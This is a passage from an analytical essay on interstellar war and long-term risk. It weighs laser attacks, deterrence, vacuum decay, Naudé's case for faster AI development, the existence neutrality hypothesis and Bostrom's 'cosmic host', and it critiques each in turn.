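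To do so, it would have to move them there, which depends on Hanson's condition of cheap, fast transport. Lasers could fire from where they are, but at a range of 100 million light-years, their targeting information would be 200 million years old when the beams arrived. Millidge's analysis therefore implies that a sudden conquest of distant galaxies is very unlikely. It is much less reassuring about a slow advance by an attacker with an overwhelming local advantage, which is the case Hanson feared.

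Surprise could also decide a war. Millidge concedes that a young civilization still clustered around its stars might take few resources to destroy. Because lasers give no warning, it would have to disperse before any attack and accept less efficient energy use and slower communication for as long as it had anyone to fear. Even a successful defense would therefore bring lasting inefficiency, much like the waste in Hanson's scenario.

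An attacker could make its projectiles harder to detect by keeping them cold and radiating their heat away from the target. Korhonen calculated that a telescope as sensitive as Hubble would detect even a primitive interstellar probe only 12 to 24 hours before impact. A mature civilization would have far better sensors, but its enemies would also have far better stealth, so we don't know whether it would detect an attack in time.

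Hacking might get around the problem of distance. The commenter at Overcoming Bias who compared settled systems to moldy oranges also pointed out that malicious code could spread through a civilization at nearly the speed of light, perhaps too fast for a warning to overtake it. Millidge left hacking out of his analysis because he expects it to favor the defender in the long run, but that is a guess about software, and the physics of space travel isn't evidence for it. New physics could also change the answer. For instance, an invader with a wormhole wouldn't need a supply line millions of light-years long.

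### Fear of retaliation

An attack can be irrational even if it would probably succeed. Korhonen considers a civilization that wants to destroy another in its own galaxy before the other becomes dangerous, and compares it with the United States in the early Cold War, when some military planners proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it had a large nuclear arsenal. To escape punishment, the attacker must find all the important targets, hit them, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and avoid provoking any third civilization. The chance of punishment is then

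P(punished) = 1 − P(found) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no third party).

If an attack has four steps and the attacker is 95 percent sure of each, the chance that at least one fails is about 19 percent. At 90 percent, it is 34 percent. To bring it below 1 percent, the attacker would have to be about 99.75 percent sure of every step. Korhonen suggests, based on estimates of what would deter nuclear powers on Earth, that the prospect of losing between 1 and 10 percent of everything might be enough to deter an attacker.

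Survivors are a lasting problem for the attacker because their population can recover. Korhonen writes that 5,000 people growing by 1 percent a year could reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. It would actually take about 1,400 years, but that is still short compared with the travel times of many interstellar attacks. An apparently weak victim might also be a decoy that a stronger civilization has set up to expose aggressors.

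The formula probably overstates the danger to the attacker, since it counts every failed attack as punished, although survivors might prefer to hide. Korhonen also excludes attacks motivated by ideology. Most importantly, deterrence works best against a civilization with a home it can't bear to lose. Between two mature civilizations, dispersal would protect the aggressor as well as the victim, so the aggressor would have little to fear from retaliation. The main argument for peace at that stage is that conquest would yield little for the effort.

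### The effect of distance

Sandberg concluded that "war looks unlikely on some size scales but not on others". In orbit around the Earth, everything is within easy reach of everything else, and attackers have the advantage. A missile fired at Mars takes months to arrive, so its target can move away. Better spacecraft might make neighboring star systems vulnerable to attack, but across a galaxy, distance might again make war impractical.

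The laser calculation changes in the same way. Between star systems ten light-years apart, the attacker's information is only 20 years out of date when the beam arrives. A habitat that changed its speed by 100 meters per second would be within about 63 million kilometers of its expected position. A single Sun-like star could power a beam that covered that whole area at more than twenty times the intensity of sunlight at Earth. Millidge agrees that defense has only a small advantage at this range. Two civilizations that settled the same galaxy at the same time would therefore be in much greater danger than two that each had their own galaxy.

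### Vacuum decay as a weapon or an accident

None of these defenses works against vacuum decay, if it is possible at all. Sandberg called it "only a local problem", because cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies away faster than the bubble can reach them. But a bubble that started on Earth today would eventually destroy everything within about 17 billion light-years, measured in today's distances, including every place that a ship leaving now could ever reach. The reach shrinks as the universe expands, and a bubble that started 100 billion years from now would reach only about 50 million light-years by the same measure.

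Vacuum decay is useless as a weapon of conquest because it leaves nothing to take and would also destroy the attacker, unless the attacker were already out of range. It would be useful only to an attacker that wanted destruction or hoped to gain something by threatening it.

An accident may be the greater worry. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, observed that every newly settled star system is another place where one could begin. If a civilization had settled 100 billion systems, and each independently had a one-in-100-billion chance of setting off vacuum decay, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63 percent.

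## Does the scenario give anyone a reason to act now?

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that dealing with hostile aliens is something "we can safely delegate to future generations", because nobody can do anything about it today. By contrast, he thought near-term choices might put civilization on a track toward the evolutionary whimper, and that a race to colonize space could be hard to stop once it had begun.

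In 2013 Bostrom came to much the same conclusion about subsequent ruination in general. He argued that the only way to influence what happens after technological maturity is to make sure that humanity reaches it in a condition that offers good prospects. He still wanted an estimate of the risk, because it affects how much a surviving future is worth. Suppose that a good future has value V, and that ruination has probability r and would destroy all of that value. Preventing extinction today then saves (1 − r)V on average, so if r is 10 percent, the effort is worth 10 percent less than if r were zero. The reduction is smaller if ruin comes late, since a civilization that flourishes for a billion years before its defeat has realized a good deal of value. It is the same for extinction by pandemic, nuclear war or AI, so it does not change which of them deserves attention first.

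Leaving the problem to later generations is safe only if they can still do whatever is necessary. They usually could, because a meeting with an extraterrestrial civilization is probably hundreds of millions of years away. Waiting would be unsafe if humanity soon made an irreversible mistake, or if the danger were already here.

### The argument for haste

The economist Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, used what he calls a thought experiment to argue the opposite, that humanity should accelerate its own AI development as a precaution. He reasoned that any advanced civilization we encounter will probably be a superintelligent AI, that it will threaten us, and that we may need AI to detect aliens and defend against them.

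One of Naudé's reasons for fear is the "dark forest", an idea from a novel by Cixin Liu in which every civilization hides because any other might destroy it. He models it as a game in which Earth either broadcasts or stays silent, and aliens who hear a broadcast can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike gives Earth a payoff of −1 and the aliens a positive payoff, the value of removing a future threat. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. Aliens who hear a broadcast therefore strike, so Earth does best to stay silent. This result follows from the payoffs, which leave out gains from trade and the risk of retaliation. A large enough value for either would make striking the worse choice.

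His other reason is that civilizations have an incentive to colonize space before their rivals do. He relies on Hanson's estimate that we should meet a grabby civilization in about 500 million years, but such a long wait undermines the case for hurrying. Bostrom remarked that even a delay of several million years is "brief" if what matters is how well humanity eventually uses the resources within its reach.

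Humanity would lose little territory by delaying its expansion. In the earlier example, two civilizations start a billion light-years apart and each expands at half the speed of light. If humanity started a million years late, the border would be 250,000 light-years closer to home, a reduction of 0.05 percent in the distance to it. Even if humanity lost that much on every side, the volume it controlled would shrink by only 0.15 percent. If value is proportional to volume, a million years of caution would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good future from 80 percent to 80.2 percent.

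Haste would be worth such a small gain only if it were almost free of risk, and Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that it is. He reported that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical, and he linked most of the biggest risks to future technology. He also warned that the shortest path to maturity may not be the best, because a civilization that gains some capabilities before it has enough insight and coordination might be doomed. Haste out of fear of aliens could also start the colonization race he warned about in 2002.

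Naudé argues in a footnote that humanity may eventually fall to an alien AI if it has no advanced AI of its own, and that having one gives it at least a small chance of survival. This compares having advanced AI with never having it, so it is an argument against a permanent ban but not a reason to build AI a few decades sooner. He also advises radio silence and not looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to keep growing until humanity can spread through the galaxy.

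A better reason to avoid delay is that it might become permanent. The draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) compares two six-month pauses in AI development. If the leading developer pauses voluntarily to check its safety mechanisms, competitors eventually catch up and the pause ends. A global moratorium won by opponents of AI through political pressure might become entrenched as attitudes stiffened and enforcement agencies gained influence. This concern is worth weighing, but it does not depend on when aliens might arrive.

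### The first settlers

How humanity settles space might matter much more than when it does so. If defense between galaxies is as strong as Millidge argued, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. Wiblin infers that a land grab lasting a few million years will almost entirely decide who owns the universe's resources, so what life from Earth does in the next few centuries could have permanent effects.

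However, a strong defense only keeps outsiders from imposing change. The settlers might still change their own values, split into factions or fight one another. Attackers also face a much smaller disadvantage within a single galaxy. Early choices about values and institutions would last only if something inside the civilization, such as a singleton, also preserved them.

If early choices do last, bad ones will too, because outsiders could not easily remove a tyranny. Wiblin therefore thinks the value of human settlement depends on things like our wisdom, our ability to coordinate, and whether we can avoid rule by small groups with cruel values. This is a reason to take care over the first settlements whether or not aliens exist.

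### What if others settled the galaxy instead?

By Bostrom's definition, the end of Earth-originating life is an existential catastrophe even if admirable aliens flourish in its place, though he noted that such a catastrophe need not be bad all things considered. He also quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a shared project to which we owe some loyalty. On that view, aliens could not simply take our place. An impartial observer would ask, as Wiblin does, whether humanity is better than the civilization that would otherwise arise later.

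Riché (2025), in *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, estimated both parts of the hypothesis. The first is that other civilizations would eventually claim most of the resources that humanity gave up by never expanding. Riché's best guess is 84 percent, with a conservative estimate of 64 percent. The second is that they would create about as much value as humanity from the same resources, for which Riché used a speculative figure of 90 percent. Multiplying 84 percent by 90 percent gives about 76 percent, so preventing human extinction would save only about a quarter of the value at stake.

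The estimate of 84 percent, which Riché read off a graph in the Center on Long-Term Risk's study, depends heavily on which theory of rational choice is used. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of an action matter. Under evidential decision theory, what the action indicates also matters, for example that exact copies of us in distant parts of a vast universe are making the same choice. A universe crowded with civilizations contains more of these copies, so it gets more weight under the evidential theory, and in such a universe others are ready to take whatever humanity leaves. Under the causal theory, the share that others would claim is at most 50 percent in one of the underlying models and at most 1 percent in the other.

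The 90 percent figure is mostly a result of ignorance. If we know nothing about aliens' values, we may have no reason to expect them to do better or worse than our descendants. But we can influence our descendants' values, unlike those of distant aliens. Riché concludes that if the hypothesis is largely right, improving humanity's future becomes more important relative to ensuring humanity's survival. A badly designed AI that spread through space could even do harm by taking resources from better civilizations.

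From an impartial point of view, conquest may be less bad than vacuum decay, which leaves nobody to benefit. Conquerors survive, and they might put what they take to good use.

### Is the Earth exposed now?

Earth's predictable orbit makes it an easy target for the lasers described earlier. Since nobody has fired one at it, Wiblin infers that no galaxy-spanning civilization exists near our galaxy, or at least no genocidal one. He considers an attack in the next thousand years very unlikely because none has come in the past billion. A simple extrapolation would put the chance at roughly one in a million.

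But only survivors can make this inference. Bostrom warned in 2002 that even if life perished on the vast majority of Earth-like planets before intelligence evolved, we would still find ourselves on one of the exceptions. Observers would look back on an unbroken record of survival both in a safe galaxy, where every Earth-like planet survives, and in a dangerous one, where only one in a thousand does. Under the self-sampling assumption, that record favors neither galaxy, but under the self-indication assumption, it favors the safe one by a thousand to one, because the safe galaxy contains a thousand times as many observers like us. Wiblin's inference therefore needs either the self-indication assumption or other evidence.

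Tegmark and Bostrom looked for such evidence in the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They reasoned that if catastrophes often sterilized regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes, including attacks by hostile robots, strike a given place less than once per 1.1 billion years on average. That would make the risk less than one in ten million per century.

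In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), the physicist Adrian Kent found an error in this argument. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first 4.6 billion years is the same whenever it formed, so we can't infer the rate from when Earth formed. The argument works only for catastrophes that would also have kept the planet from forming or bearing life. Kent thought hostile robots would be more likely to colonize existing planets than to wait for ages where one might form.

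This objection holds for raiders who destroy a planet and move on. It is weaker against grabby civilizations, because they stay. It does not apply to vacuum decay, because no habitable planet can later form in a region the bubble has destroyed.

The speed of light is a better reason for reassurance than the Earth's long survival. Aliens who attack only technological rivals had no reason to strike during the past billion years, so the lack of an attack is weak evidence that they don't exist. But they must first learn that humanity has become a rival, and our radio signals have been traveling for little more than a century. An attack would also take time to reach us. Only aliens within about 550 light-years, a tiny part of the galaxy, could detect those signals and hit the Earth within the next thousand years.

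Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly put backups of its civilization on random orbits around the solar system within a thousand years, though he finds it "kind of crazy" that we might feel pressure to do so soon. Self-sufficient backups would also protect against disasters on Earth, which is a much better reason to build them.

### Messages from space

A message could reach us long before any settlers. If a civilization starts broadcasting when it begins to expand, and expands at speed v, then a fraction 1 − (v/c)³ of the region its signals have reached is still unsettled, where c is the speed of light. That fraction is 88 percent at 0.5c, 27 percent at 0.9c, and 3 percent at 0.99c. If civilizations expand very fast, which is one explanation for why we see no sign of them, most planets will have little time to receive a message before the settlers arrive.

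Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, concluded that nobody could be certain a complex message was harmless if reading it took a computer. The message might contain a program, or even an entire AI. They still judged the risk to be very small and the possible benefit very large, and strongly encouraged people to read any message that arrives. This seems reasonable for text and pictures but less convincing for an alien AI, because humanity could read the rest of the message without running the program.

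Scientists are already revising the principles for handling a detection, which the International Academy of Astronautics first adopted in 1989. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft that calls for independent checks of any apparent detection, and for no reply until the United Nations and other international bodies have considered the matter. The wording on replies was contentious and changed from draft to draft. Garrett and colleagues hoped for a vote by the end of 2025 and a formal presentation in 2026. A rule about replies would not address the danger Hippke and Learned describe, of running code we receive.

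### Rules for expansion and a "cosmic host"

If every new settlement is another place where vacuum decay could begin, as Ord observed, humanity might want rules in place before it settles other star systems. One proposal is to bar any group from owning enough resources to cause a galaxy-wide disaster. This would require a powerful enforcer, which might become corrupt or cause the disaster itself. Settlements could instead police one another, but that would fail if a few of them pooled their resources. Running every star system with the same AI would make the systems' behavior more predictable, but they would all share the same flaws.

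Aliens make all of these plans harder, because humanity cannot limit how many of them there are or assume that they will accept its rules. A civilization that stayed small might have little say in any agreement among its neighbors, which is a reason to expand sooner. But nobody knows whether vacuum decay is possible or how much energy would trigger it, so it is too early to choose among these plans.

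Bostrom's 2002 paper considered conquest, but his 2024 draft considered cooperation with other powers. He argued that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilizations, superintelligent AIs, simulators or gods. His case rests largely on the possibility that we live in a simulation, or that the universe is infinite or one of many. He thought it arguably unlikely that the observable universe contains other civilizations, and much of the host might therefore never be able to reach us.

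Bostrom suggested that such beings could cooperate without contact by predicting one another's choices and adjusting their own. Shared norms might arise this way, and we might have both moral and self-interested reasons to respect them. He therefore recommended that any superintelligence we build be a "good cosmic citizen", cooperative and modest in its demands.

Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred, so a civilization with human values may have little reason to risk a war for more territory.

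*What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Bostrom's idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs would want, whether aliens would expand, and whether very different minds would come to think alike. This is a serious weakness, because without them we can hardly guess what the host's norms would be. They might even require things we would find abhorrent. But an AI that keeps agreements and does not try to take everything would be safer for the people living with it, even if there is no host.
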